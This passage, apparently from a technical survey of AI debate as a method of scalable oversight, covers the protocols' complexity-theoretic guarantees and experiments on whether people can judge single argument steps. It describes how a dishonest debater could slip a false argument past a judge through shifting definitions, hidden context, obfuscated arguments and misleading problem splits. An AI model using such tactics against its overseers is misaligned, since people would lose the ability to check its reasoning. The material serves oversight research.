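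Debate adds an opponent, Bob, who names clause 618. The verifier asks a rater about that clause alone. If the rater rejects it, Bob wins. If the law had been sound, the rater would have approved whichever clause Bob named, and Alice would have won. The verifier needs only one query in either case because Bob has already searched the law, using predictions instead of human answers.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general version of the negative half of this example. In the random oracle model (ROM), there are $t$-step computations that a single prover can't prove to a verifier unless the number of oracle queries grows in proportion to $t$. This holds even if the two exchange many messages and the verifier can run for far more than $t$ steps.

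Cryptography doesn't solve this problem. For an ordinary computation of $t$ steps with no oracle queries, cryptographic proofs can cut the verifier's time to a power of $\log t$, because they only have to resist cheaters with limited resources. But in Barbara and colleagues' construction, cheating takes no more resources than honesty, because the cheater runs the honest prover's program and reverses the answer to one crucial query.

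### What a single prover can still do

Chen and colleagues looked for conditions under which one prover is enough. They were concerned that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful, and that developers may not have such a pair. One condition concerns the task and the other the oracle.

A computation is *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers. This must hold even if a changed answer leads $M$ to ask different questions later. In the simplest protocol for this case, the prover runs $M$ and records every question and answer. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot alter any entry later. Next, the prover proves that $M$ accepts if the recorded answers are right. This step involves no oracle, so standard methods work.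 Finally, the verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random and checks them with the oracle.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers are false, the random checks miss all of them with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

If fewer are false, they can't affect the output. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the verifier needs 200 queries, whether the task involves ten thousand judgments or ten million.

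The other condition is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover then encodes all its questions in one polynomial $G$ and all the answers in another polynomial $F$. If any answer is false, $F$ differs from $\mathcal{O}(G)$ almost everywhere, so comparing the two at one random point will almost certainly reveal the error. In the table, $d$ is the number of layers of questions, where questions in one layer can depend on answers from earlier layers.

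| Condition | Oracle queries by the verifier | Cheating provers it can resist |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-robust task, many rounds | about $d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors | any |
| $\varepsilon$-robust task, fixed number of rounds | $2/\varepsilon$ | those limited to polynomial time |
| low-degree oracle | 1 | those limited to polynomial time |

Robustness is plausible for some human tasks. For example, a meta-analysis of 400 studies may reach the same conclusion even if it wrongly includes two of them. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement wherever people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer isn't very meaningful. They suggest that developers could create robustness by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote.

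A majority vote on each clause wouldn't help with the thousand-clause law. With five raters per clause there are 5,000 answers, but a cheating prover only has to falsify three about the same clause. The task is therefore robust only for $\varepsilon$ below $3/5{,}000$, and the protocol needs more than 3,333 queries, while checking every clause once takes 1,000. Adding raters doesn't change this, because the total number of answers grows about as fast as the number needed to reverse one clause. The caffeine study may also have a weak point, if its whole result depends on one early decision about what counts as learning. *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI's 2025 list of open problems, expects that most practical computations will have at least one point where a mistake could ruin the result.

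When a task is robust, the single-prover protocol needs no opponent and is also less vulnerable than debate to a rater's rare mistakes. It checks randomly chosen answers, so those mistakes seldom matter, whereas debaters can steer the debate toward them.

The low-degree condition doesn't describe people. The verifier makes one query about a random point, which is almost never an ordinary question, so a rater would face the same problem as with study 5. The condition suits a database better, because anyone who holds the complete table can calculate the value at such a point. Doing this for people would require first collecting their answers to every possible question. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their other protocols.

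### What the oracle takes for granted

Treating a person as a function simplifies human judgment in several ways. A function always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues relax this in part of their paper by letting the answers vary at random. Their oracle also has to answer yes or no, but Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2024 follow-up adds "I don't know" as a third answer.

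The oracle's answer also depends only on the text of the question. That text can include background information, and changing the wording makes a different question, which the oracle may answer differently. But the rater's mood, the previous question, and who is asking are not inputs to the function. This matters in debate because a step reaches a rater only after Bob has challenged it. A rater who knows this may look harder for a fault than one who sees the same step in a random audit, while the oracle would give the same answer in both cases. Alice also has some influence when she writes the plan and its justification, because the rater reads her wording.

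Because the oracle's answers also define what is correct, an honest debater has to defend including a flawed study if raters approve it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and that developers usually train a *reward model* to imitate human ratings from a limited sample. In practice, then, the verifier may query a model that imperfectly imitates fallible raters. They ask whether their results could still hold if the oracle answered a small or randomly chosen set of questions incorrectly.

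Finally, the model assumes that both debaters can predict the oracle perfectly. This is a strong requirement, because a debater has to be right about a whole chain of judgments. Suppose Alice predicts raters correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, on a task with 1,000 questions. She makes ten mistakes on average, and the chance that she makes none is about 0.004 percent. An opponent who finds a single mistake wins, even if Alice's conclusion is right. To have a 90 percent chance of making no mistakes, she would need an error rate of about one in 10,000.

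Bob's mistakes help a dishonest Alice. Suppose the law contains one bad clause, and Bob also predicts raters with 99 percent accuracy. He will probably suspect the bad clause, but also about ten good ones. If he can't rank his suspicions, he has roughly a one in eleven chance of naming the bad clause. The single query in the example worked only because Bob knew which clause was bad.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to assume the models predict human judgment perfectly, and they leave open whether debaters could succeed with only an approximately correct oracle $\mathcal{O}'$. In their protocol for randomly varying answers, the verifier tolerates small errors in the probabilities that Alice states, but not a large error on even one question if Bob finds it.

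Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2024 extension adds a second oracle for things that the debaters know and people don't, which makes it possible to study obfuscated arguments. But it still assumes that the debaters know every answer a person would give. The prover-estimator protocol also needs accurate predictions, because the honest prover has to estimate probabilities well enough to know which subclaim to pursue. UK AISI lists reducing that accuracy requirement as an open problem.

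## How can a judge settle a debate by checking one step?

In the thousand-clause law, a rater could judge any clause without looking at the others. In most long tasks, though, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so one wrong judgment near the start can change everything after it. For these tasks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) designed two protocols in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step. The verifier then checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Both protocols treat human judgment as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

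### Halving the disagreement

Suppose a small version of the caffeine review covers eight studies. The instructions are to take the studies in order, ask a rater whether each one is sound, keep a running count of the sound ones, and answer yes if the final count is at least five. The rater would call only four sound, so the correct answer is no, but Alice argues for yes.

| Study | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
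|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the rater accept it? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| True count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alice's count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the midpoint protocol, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice claims a final count of 5 and states the count at the halfway point. She says it is 3 after study 4, which is true.
2. Bob names the half that contains an error. He picks studies 5 to 8, over which Alice needs the count to rise from 3 to 5.
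3. Alice gives a midpoint for those four studies, a count of 5 after study 6. Bob picks studies 5 and 6.
4. Alice says that the count is 4 after study 5. Bob picks study 5.
5. The verifier asks a rater about study 5. The rater rejects it, so the count should have stayed at 3, and Alice loses.

Alice couldn't have avoided detection by choosing another midpoint. If she had admitted in step 4 that the count was still 3 after study 5, then study 6 would have had to raise it by two. The verifier could have rejected that increase without asking anyone.

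In general, Alice states a *configuration*, which is a complete snapshot of the computation at one moment. Neither the instructions $M$ nor the oracle's answers change, so each configuration leads to exactly one other after a given number of steps. If both halves of a run were correct, the whole run would be correct too. A false claim about the whole therefore makes at least one half false, whatever midpoint Alice chooses, and Bob can find that half by running $M$ himself. After about $\log_2 T$ halvings of a $T$-step run, the false claim covers a single step. An honest Alice gives the true midpoint each time, so every half that Bob can pick is correct and the last step passes the check. (In the paper's pseudocode, the debate continues in the half that Bob did *not* name. The proof needs the half he named.)

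A run of a million steps takes 20 halvings. Irving and colleagues applied the same method to exponentially long runs, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only runs that the honest side can carry out. If a snapshot has size $S$, the honest debater needs time $O(T \log T)$, where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most proportional to". The verifier needs time $O(S \log T)$, mostly to check that each snapshot has a valid form, and makes at most one oracle query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such debates *doubly efficient* because both the honest debater and the verifier run quickly.

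The best cited single-prover method takes the verifier roughly $S^2$ time. It also relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work with an oracle.

The weak point of the midpoint protocol is that its snapshots can be large. An AI system that edits a 500-page contract may have the whole contract in memory. Each snapshot would then contain all 500 pages, and the verifier would have to process about 20 such snapshots for a million-step run.

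### Pointing to one line

The transcript protocol avoids the snapshots:

1. Alice writes a transcript of the whole computation, with one entry per step. Wherever the instructions call for human judgment, she writes her prediction of the answer.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks whether the disputed entry follows from them, asking a rater if the step involves judgment. If the entry follows, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

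In the caffeine example, all of Alice's counts from study 5 onward are wrong, but only the count for study 5 fails this check. Her count for study 8 is 5 when it should be 4, but it follows correctly from her previous count of 5, since study 8 was rejected. Bob would lose if he pointed there, so he has to point to study 5, where the error began.

Such a place always exists. Let $y$ be the true transcript and $a$ the one that Alice writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write $I(t)$ for the *relevant coordinates* of step $t$, meaning the transcript entries that $M$ reads when it computes entry $t$. The rule for that step, which may include an oracle query, is a function $g_t$:

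$$y_t = g_t\big(y_{I(t)}\big)$$

Suppose Alice's final answer is false. Her transcript then differs from the true one somewhere, first at position $t$. Every position in $I(t)$ comes before $t$, so Alice's entries there match the true transcript. Applying the rule to them gives $y_t$, but Alice wrote something else. Entry $t$ therefore fails the check, and Bob can find it by running $M$ and looking for the first difference. If Alice's transcript is correct, no entry fails.

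The proof needs every entry to depend only on earlier ones. If an argument could support claim A with claim B and claim B with claim A, both claims could pass the check and still be false.

The verifier can safely accept the entries in $I(t)$ without checking them because Bob could have challenged any of them instead. A single prover has no opponent to challenge its entries, so in one of Chen and colleagues' protocols it has to send checksums of each layer of answers at the start and later prove that the layers fit together.

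Bob supplies the list $I(t)$, and the proof assumes it is correct. If he could name the wrong earlier entries, he might make a correct step look false. This problem does not arise if the instructions determine in advance which entries each step uses, because the verifier can then work out the list from $t$.

*Cross-examination* lets the debaters and the verifier question independent copies of each debater that can't communicate with each other, and lets the verifier read only parts of the transcript. With language models, a developer can run several copies or remove earlier messages from a model's context. A copy of Alice asked for entry 5 then has no information about Bob's challenge, so it can't adapt the entry to that challenge. Barnes and Christiano, who introduced cross-examination, found that it expands the class of problems that unlimited debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, where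 every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be too long to write down, but copies of a debater can still answer questions about any part of it.

In the table, $l$ is the length of a question to the oracle.

| | Midpoint protocol | Transcript protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | about $\log T$ snapshots of size $S$ | $T$ entries |
| Honest debater's time | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(T \log T)$ |
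| Verifier's time | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ |
| Oracle queries by the verifier | at most 1 | at most 1 |

In the transcript protocol, the verifier's time no longer depends on the size of the memory. If a rater needs only one clause of the contract and two definitions, the verifier handles only that text and the addresses of the entries. The factor $\log T$ is the length of an address.

### How many bits does the verifier read?

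Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function $f$, written $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, as the smallest number of bits that a verifier can read and still always pick the right winner when the honest side plays well. The count includes bits of both the input and the transcript. The debate can be any length, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Their main upper bound applies the transcript protocol to a *circuit*, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two earlier bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then writes the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the final gate if Alice's own transcript gives his answer. The verifier reads the gate number, the value of that gate, and its two inputs. Everyone knows how the gates connect, so Bob can't misstate what a gate depends on. For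 a circuit with $s$ gates, the gate number takes $\log_2 s$ bits, which gives

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

For example, a circuit of 999,999 gates can determine whether a million-bit input contains an odd number of ones. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Twenty bits are enough to number the gates, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, so the verifier reads 23 bits.

The verifier needs at least 20 reads. It can choose each position to read based on the bits it has already seen, so with $q$ reads it can reach at most $2^q - 1$ different positions over all possible sequences of bit values. The correct answer here depends on every input bit, so the verifier must be able to reach all million input positions, and 19 reads would cover at most 524,287.

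In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is too strong. For a function that depends on all its input bits, 20 is a minimum, and the number of reads that their protocol requires grows with the circuit:

| Gates, for an input of $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ bits | Bits in Bob's pointer | Total bits read |
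|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 20 | 23 |
| $n^2$ | 40 | 43 |
| $n^3$ | 60 | 63 |

These totals are upper bounds, and another protocol may do better on a particular problem. For shallow circuits made of AND and OR gates, the debaters can walk from the output to an input bit, choosing one wire at each gate. The debater who says an AND gate outputs 0 has to choose a wire into it that carries 0, and the debater who says an OR gate outputs 1 has to choose one that carries 1. The verifier reads their choices and the input bit they reach. This protocol takes one more read than the depth of the circuit, so it works well for short, wide circuits and badly for long, narrow ones.

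The slow growth in the table extends far beyond problems with small circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a verifier can decide with $O(\log n)$ reads are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus an *advice string* of polynomial length, which can depend on the input's length but not on its content.

The proof that $O(\log n)$ reads are enough for PSPACE/poly starts with an ordinary debate before a polynomial-time judge. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to a gate he claims is wrong. The new verifier checks that one gate instead of reading the debate. The judge's circuit has polynomial size, say $n^k$, so this takes about $k \log_2 n + 3$ reads. In the other direction, a verifier that makes $a \log_2 n$ reads can reach only about $n^a$ positions across all possible runs. The debaters can skip any round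 that the verifier never looks at, and a table of polynomial length, used as the advice string, can describe everything the verifier does. So no fixed multiple of $\log n$ is enough for problems outside PSPACE/poly.

The amount of computation the debaters need varies greatly within this class. Honest debaters only have to evaluate about a million gates for the million-gate circuit, but they may need exponential time for the hardest problems in PSPACE, as in the original theorem.

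Letting the verifier make random choices barely reduces the number of reads it needs. For each input position $i$, take two inputs that differ only at $i$ and have opposite correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a single transcript that could arise from either input. The debater arguing for 0 plays honestly for the input whose answer is 0, and the debater arguing for 1 plays honestly for the other. The verifier can therefore tell the inputs apart only by reading bit $i$. With fewer than $\log_2 n - 3$ reads, it can reach fewer than $n/8$ positions, so it misses bit $i$ in more than 7/8 of the pairs. In each of those pairs it gives both inputs the same answer and is wrong on one, so its average error rate is above 7/16. Random choices can't lower this average. A verifier with an error rate of at most 1/3 therefore needs at least 17 reads for a million-bit input.

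### Bits read are not human judgments

The 2026 paper uses the number of reads to measure how much human oversight is needed, but each read in the model is one bit of the input or the transcript. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 reads are used to read Bob's pointer, a line number that a person would take in at a glance and a program could follow without a person. The other three are used to check one logic gate, which requires no human judgment. The model contains no human oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how adding one would change the number of reads.

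A task with a human oracle can instead require few queries but many bits. Suppose Bob challenges Alice's prediction about one caffeine study, and the rater needs the study's full text, which is 30,000 characters long. At eight bits per character, the verifier reads 240,000 bits to put one question to one person. This debate has the lowest possible query count, even though the rater may need an hour to answer. To estimate how much human time a debate takes, a developer would have to know how many questions reach people and how long each one takes to answer.

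### Checking random bits of a debate

The minimum of 17 reads seems to contradict a much older theorem. In the *probabilistically checkable debates* of Condon and colleagues, a randomized verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the input is. The verifier always accepts a true claim if its defender plays well, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 if the opponent plays well. Deciding whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones is a problem in PSPACE, so a constant number of reads should be enough.

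The two theorems are based on different counts of the verifier's reads. Condon and colleagues count only the bits it reads from the debate, not those it reads from the input. In the example, their verifier could ignore the debate and count the ones itself, which would take a million reads under the 2026 definition. The lower bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues depends on the verifier missing an input bit, which can't happen if the verifier reads the whole input.

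Randomness also matters much more when the bits a verifier reads from the input don't count toward its limit. Instead of following Bob's pointer, the verifier in a probabilistically checkable debate tosses about $\log n$ coins and uses them, together with the input, to choose which bits of the debate to read. Condon and colleagues note that without the coin tosses, a verifier that reads a constant number of bits of the debate can decide only the problems in P, which it could solve without any debate.

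A judge who checks a few random bits of an ordinary transcript would almost always miss a single false entry among a million. The debaters must therefore write in a format in which a false claim causes errors in many places. Condon and colleagues make each player restate earlier moves in every round, so a player who stalls or contradicts an earlier move leaves evidence in many rounds. They then use the PCP theorem so that the judge can read a few bits instead of a few whole rounds.

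*Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, by Drucker, gives a more compact format. Drucker calls a debate *stable* if, whenever the claim is false, the opponent can make the final record differ in a constant fraction of its bits from every record that would win for the claim. To make the debate stable, the debaters use a code designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. The defender of the claim then adds a proof that the verifier can check at random positions. The length of the whole debate is proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit, up to logarithmic factors. Drucker estimates that with the method of Condon and colleagues, the length would grow at least as the cube of the circuit's size.

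These formats are poorly suited to human judges. They rely on the PCP theorem, so they can't handle an arbitrary oracle. A person also can't interpret a random bit of an encoded debate, but can read the step Bob points to. The transcript protocol is therefore more relevant to human oversight than checking a constant number of bits, even though its pointer grows with the length of the computation. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) instead limits the verifier to constant memory and a constant number of coin tosses, but lets it read the debate from start to finish.

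### What the argument has to look like

The transcript protocol works only if Alice can write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the midpoint protocol she writes less, but both debaters must still be able to carry out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* examines an apparent way around this requirement. Suppose an argument has 1,000 large steps that only the debaters understand, and each expands into 1,000 small steps that people can judge. The full transcript would have a million entries. Alice could instead write only the large steps, let Bob pick one, and expand it, for a total of 2,000 entries.

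This shortcut is safe only if Bob knows which large step is false. In an obfuscated argument, such as the one about the product of two secret primes, he doesn't know and would have to expand all 1,000 large steps to find out. That would produce the million entries the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Each step must also depend on few earlier entries. An ordinary step reads a constant number of them, and a step that consults the oracle reads as many as the question contains. The running count qualifies because each new count depends only on the previous count and one study. A step such as "taken together, these 400 studies show that caffeine helps" doesn't qualify if the rater has to weigh all the studies at once. The protocol would still make only one oracle query, but that query would contain the entire literature, making $l$ nearly as long as the task itself. Alice would have to replace the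 overall judgment with a chain of smaller ones, as the instructions for a statistical analysis do. For some judgments, there may be no chain that people would accept as equivalent.

Finally, the entries in $I(t)$ and the oracle must determine whether a step is right. If raters disagree about study 5, there is no single true count after it, so the proof can no longer rely on there being a first entry that differs from the true transcript. Answers that vary at random need a separate protocol.

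A rater can also misjudge a step because relevant context is hidden. Suppose entry 12 of a caffeine review defines a "sound" study as one with at least 50 participants, and entry 300 calls a study with 40 participants sound. If $I(300)$ includes entry 12, the rater sees the definition and rejects the step. If the rater sees only the study and the word "sound", the step may look fine, and Bob loses although he found a real error. The formal model rules this out by defining $I(t)$ to contain everything the step uses. In a written argument, someone has to decide what belongs in that list, and people may still misjudge the step when they see it without the rest of the argument.

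## Can people judge one step of an argument in isolation?

The one-step protocols need arguments in which each step is right or wrong given only a few earlier entries, and a person who sees only those entries must be able to tell which. Computer programs meet the first requirement by design, but arguments in ordinary language often don't. In the most direct experiment, people judged arguments about movie reviews one step at a time and disagreed widely. A standard strict enough to reject most false claims also rejected more than half of the true ones. Mathematical solutions meet the requirements better, although graders who agree that a solution contains an error often disagree about where it is.

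### How every step can look right when the argument is wrong

A word can change its meaning from one step to the next. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7):

1. There are three primes between 0 and 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.
3. So there are five primes up to 10.

Steps 1 and 2 are both true if "between" includes the endpoints, because both ranges then include 5. Step 3 follows only if no number counts twice. A judge who sees one step will probably read "between" in the way that makes that step true, but no single reading makes all three steps true.

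A step can also depend on context that the judge doesn't see. Suppose Alice claims that a film is about high-school activists, and quotes a review that calls them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The quotes seem to support her, but the rest of the review makes clear that the activists are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. This example comes from an experiment by the research organization Ought (2020), described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Extra text can reverse the verdict here, unlike in mathematics, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more. So nobody can be sure that a short list of quotes is enough without knowing the rest of the review.

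In other arguments, each step is acceptable but the combination isn't. Suppose the judge agrees that 200 milligrams of caffeine a day is safe for a healthy adult. Alice argues that if 200 is safe, so is 210, and if 210 is safe, so is 220. After 100 such steps, she concludes that 1,200 milligrams is safe. Ten milligrams makes no noticeable difference, so the judge may accept any one of these steps. Bob can be sure the conclusion is false without being able to identify a faulty step. The oracle model handles this case badly because the oracle's answers define what is correct, so 1,200 milligrams would count as safe even if the same people would reject that dose when asked about it directly.

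*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced a test made of texts whose individual claims are all correct but whose overall narrative is false. Checking the claims one at a time can't reveal that the narrative is false.

Finally, the way Alice divides a question can hide the assumption that Bob disputes. Consider an argument for a new bus line:

1. The line carries 2,000 passengers a day and saves each of them ten minutes, or about 333 hours in total.
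2. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $5,000.
3. The line costs $4,000 a day to run, so it is worth having.

Suppose these figures are right, but the new bus lane delays drivers by 400 hours a day. Step 3 depends on the unstated assumption that only passengers' time and running costs matter. A judge who sees the two totals and the conclusion will find nothing wrong with the arithmetic.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all parties agree at the start on a simple algorithm that accepts or rejects each proposed division of a problem. In their protocol, a debater whose division is rejected loses immediately. When the problem is counting primes, the algorithm only has to check that the ranges cover every number once, but for the bus line it would need a complete list of everything the line affects.

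### Ambiguity in human debates

Shifting definitions caused trouble in some of the first debates between people. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

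The researchers began with free-form debates, which didn't work reliably even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions, or frame the problem misleadingly and then make true claims within that framing. The researchers therefore made debaters split their answers into subclaims and pursue one disagreement at a time.

Ambiguity became a serious obstacle in the narrower debates. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement would increase when the air escaped, making water spill over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, and the debater used whichever meaning suited the step being challenged. To expose this, the honest debater had to explain what the phrase meant in each of two steps, within a small character limit, to a judge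 who knew little physics.

The team added cross-examination to address this problem. In the example about primes, Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, he challenges step 3, and if it says no, he challenges step 2. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team had them return to an earlier point, commit to a definition, and replay the debate from there.

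Cross-examination helped in several examples, but the team had stopped making statistical comparisons by then and was looking for failures, so there is no success rate. The judges could also consult earlier rounds for context. The work is good evidence that ambiguity is a practical problem, but it doesn't show how well people judge a step in isolation.

### Movie reviews, one step at a time

Ought tested isolated judgment more strictly. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotes. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Participants saw a step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true, given the material supporting it. At least four people judged each step, and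 an argument passed only if all its steps did.

The main analysis covered 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. For comparison, some participants saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotes but no subclaims. For each format, Ought chose the passing standard that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 percent of accepted claims true.

| Format | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
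|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes, judged step by step | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The evidence helped the judges, but dividing it into about four steps was not clearly better than presenting it as a single step. The results also depended heavily on the passing standard, which Ought chose after seeing the data. In the last row, a step failed if its most skeptical judge, roughly speaking, gave it less than a 23 percent chance of being true. Under a different standard, which required the 25th percentile of the judgments to exceed 50 percent, nine of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed.

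The standard mattered so much because participants gave very different answers about the same step. The experiment doesn't show whether one person would give the same answer twice. Participants also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50 percent, even when the experts had written the claim to be false.

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttal could see the gap but was only allowed to use quotes, and a quote couldn't be used to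 show that something was missing.

These cases are better evidence of why judgments fail than of how often they fail. Ought employees wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, and some participants saw several steps of the same argument. Recent debate experiments don't usually test judgments of single steps. In the study by Carro and colleagues, for example, judges decide after three rounds of argument. The closest recent work on single steps comes from mathematics and physics, where researchers need to know which line of an AI-written solution is wrong.

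### Do graders find the same error?

Experts often agree that a solution is wrong without agreeing where the error is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written solutions to very hard physics questions. In a pilot, six annotators independently graded 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4 percent of the time on the exact step. Counting a neighboring step as a match raised that figure to 64.3 percent. The main study compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two AI models. On solutions with both kinds of label, the two agreed 79.3 percent of the time on whether there was an error. When both labels named a step, it was the same step 51.4 percent of the time.

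These figures measure the judge's task only indirectly. In a debate, Bob finds the error and the judge rules only on the step he names. Yeadon and colleagues found that either of two neighboring steps could often be defended as the first error, so graders who chose different steps might have accepted a challenge to either. The disagreement still matters for Bob, who has to predict which step a particular rater will reject.

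People can agree much more closely when the material is simpler. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, three evaluators marked errors in each reasoning step, and each pair agreed 89 to 93 percent of the time. Published test sets can make step-level judgment look easier than it is by leaving out the cases that divided people most. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, three annotators looked for the first wrong step, and the final version includes only cases in which a majority agreed.

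An argument may still hold even when everyone agrees that one of its steps is false. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement as an error, even if the solution later corrected it. Of 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained an error, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of these. The others were side remarks, small numerical slips, or mistakes that the solution corrected or didn't use. If Alice wrote like the models that produced these solutions, and Bob could win by naming any false statement, she could lose almost one in six of the debates in which she had the right answer.

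The rules could require the judge to ignore harmless errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of proof writing and checking, makes this distinction by labeling errors "fatal" or "recoverable". But the judge would then need to know how the rest of the argument uses the disputed step, and can't learn that from the step alone. Alice could reduce the problem by leaving out everything her conclusion doesn't need.

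Proofs can also fail without containing a false step. In a user study of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps people check proofs written in ordinary language, experts reviewed 137 proofs and found that 24 were incomplete even though every step was correct. This is the mathematical version of the missing evidence in Ought's experiment. For a similar reason, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which uses many AI agents for research in mathematics, checks the whole proof at the end for omitted cases, definitions that change between sections, and earlier results used under the wrong assumptions.

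### What happens when the judge sees less?

Removing irrelevant context can help. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, asked models to classify each step of a solution as correct or as one of several kinds of error. The models saw either all earlier steps or only the ones they had identified as the step's premises. On grade-school problems, showing only the premises raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 68.5 to 79.8 percent. But it also made models more likely to reject correct steps. On correct solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 91.8 percent.

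In a one-step debate, the judge is supposed to accept a valid step even if its premises are false, so some of the errors that models miss don't matter there. Mukherjee and colleagues separate steps that are wrong in themselves from steps that are valid but rest on an earlier mistake. GPT-4o, shown all the earlier steps, recognized only 13 percent of the second kind in one set of flawed solutions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also reports that some models fail to notice that a later step depends on a false earlier one, while larger models do better.

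Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough approach in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. A model first rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the results it uses from other modules are correct. In one competition proof, an early result was that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later step treated this as proof that all nonzero members of $S$ have the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten module put the two statements side by side, and the checker detected that they differed.

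Expert referees had identified 24 errors in 16 research-level proofs. One run of this method found 66 percent of them, while a model that read each original proof as a whole found 54 percent. The share of reported errors that were false alarms was similar for both. On competition problems, grading the original steps one by one worked less well than the full method, whether or not the model also saw the whole solution. But a model that read the entire rewritten proof at once did better than one that read the original, so part of the improvement comes from stating the premises clearly rather than from judging each step separately.

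Strict local checking can also reject good arguments. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared two methods on 21 proofs. A model that read whole proofs caught eight of the ten invalid ones. A step-by-step checker with explicit local context rejected all ten but failed to verify three valid proofs.

Yeadon and colleagues showed eight models a problem and its solution only up to the current step, and asked whether that step introduced the first error. The models found the exact error in 19.6 percent of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1 percent when they saw the whole solution. Later steps may help a judge by showing what an earlier one was meant to do. But the models also had to make a separate decision at every step, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hiding later steps.

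Mathematics is probably a favorable case for judging single steps. Its definitions are usually fixed, a step either follows or doesn't, and a finite list of premises can be complete. In looser arguments, a judge often has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and a fact missing from the premises can change the answer. Lack of expertise can't be the whole reason people struggle to judge steps. The physics questions were difficult even for specialists, but Ought's participants still struggled with quotes from movie reviews, which anyone can understand.

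### Restating each step with its context

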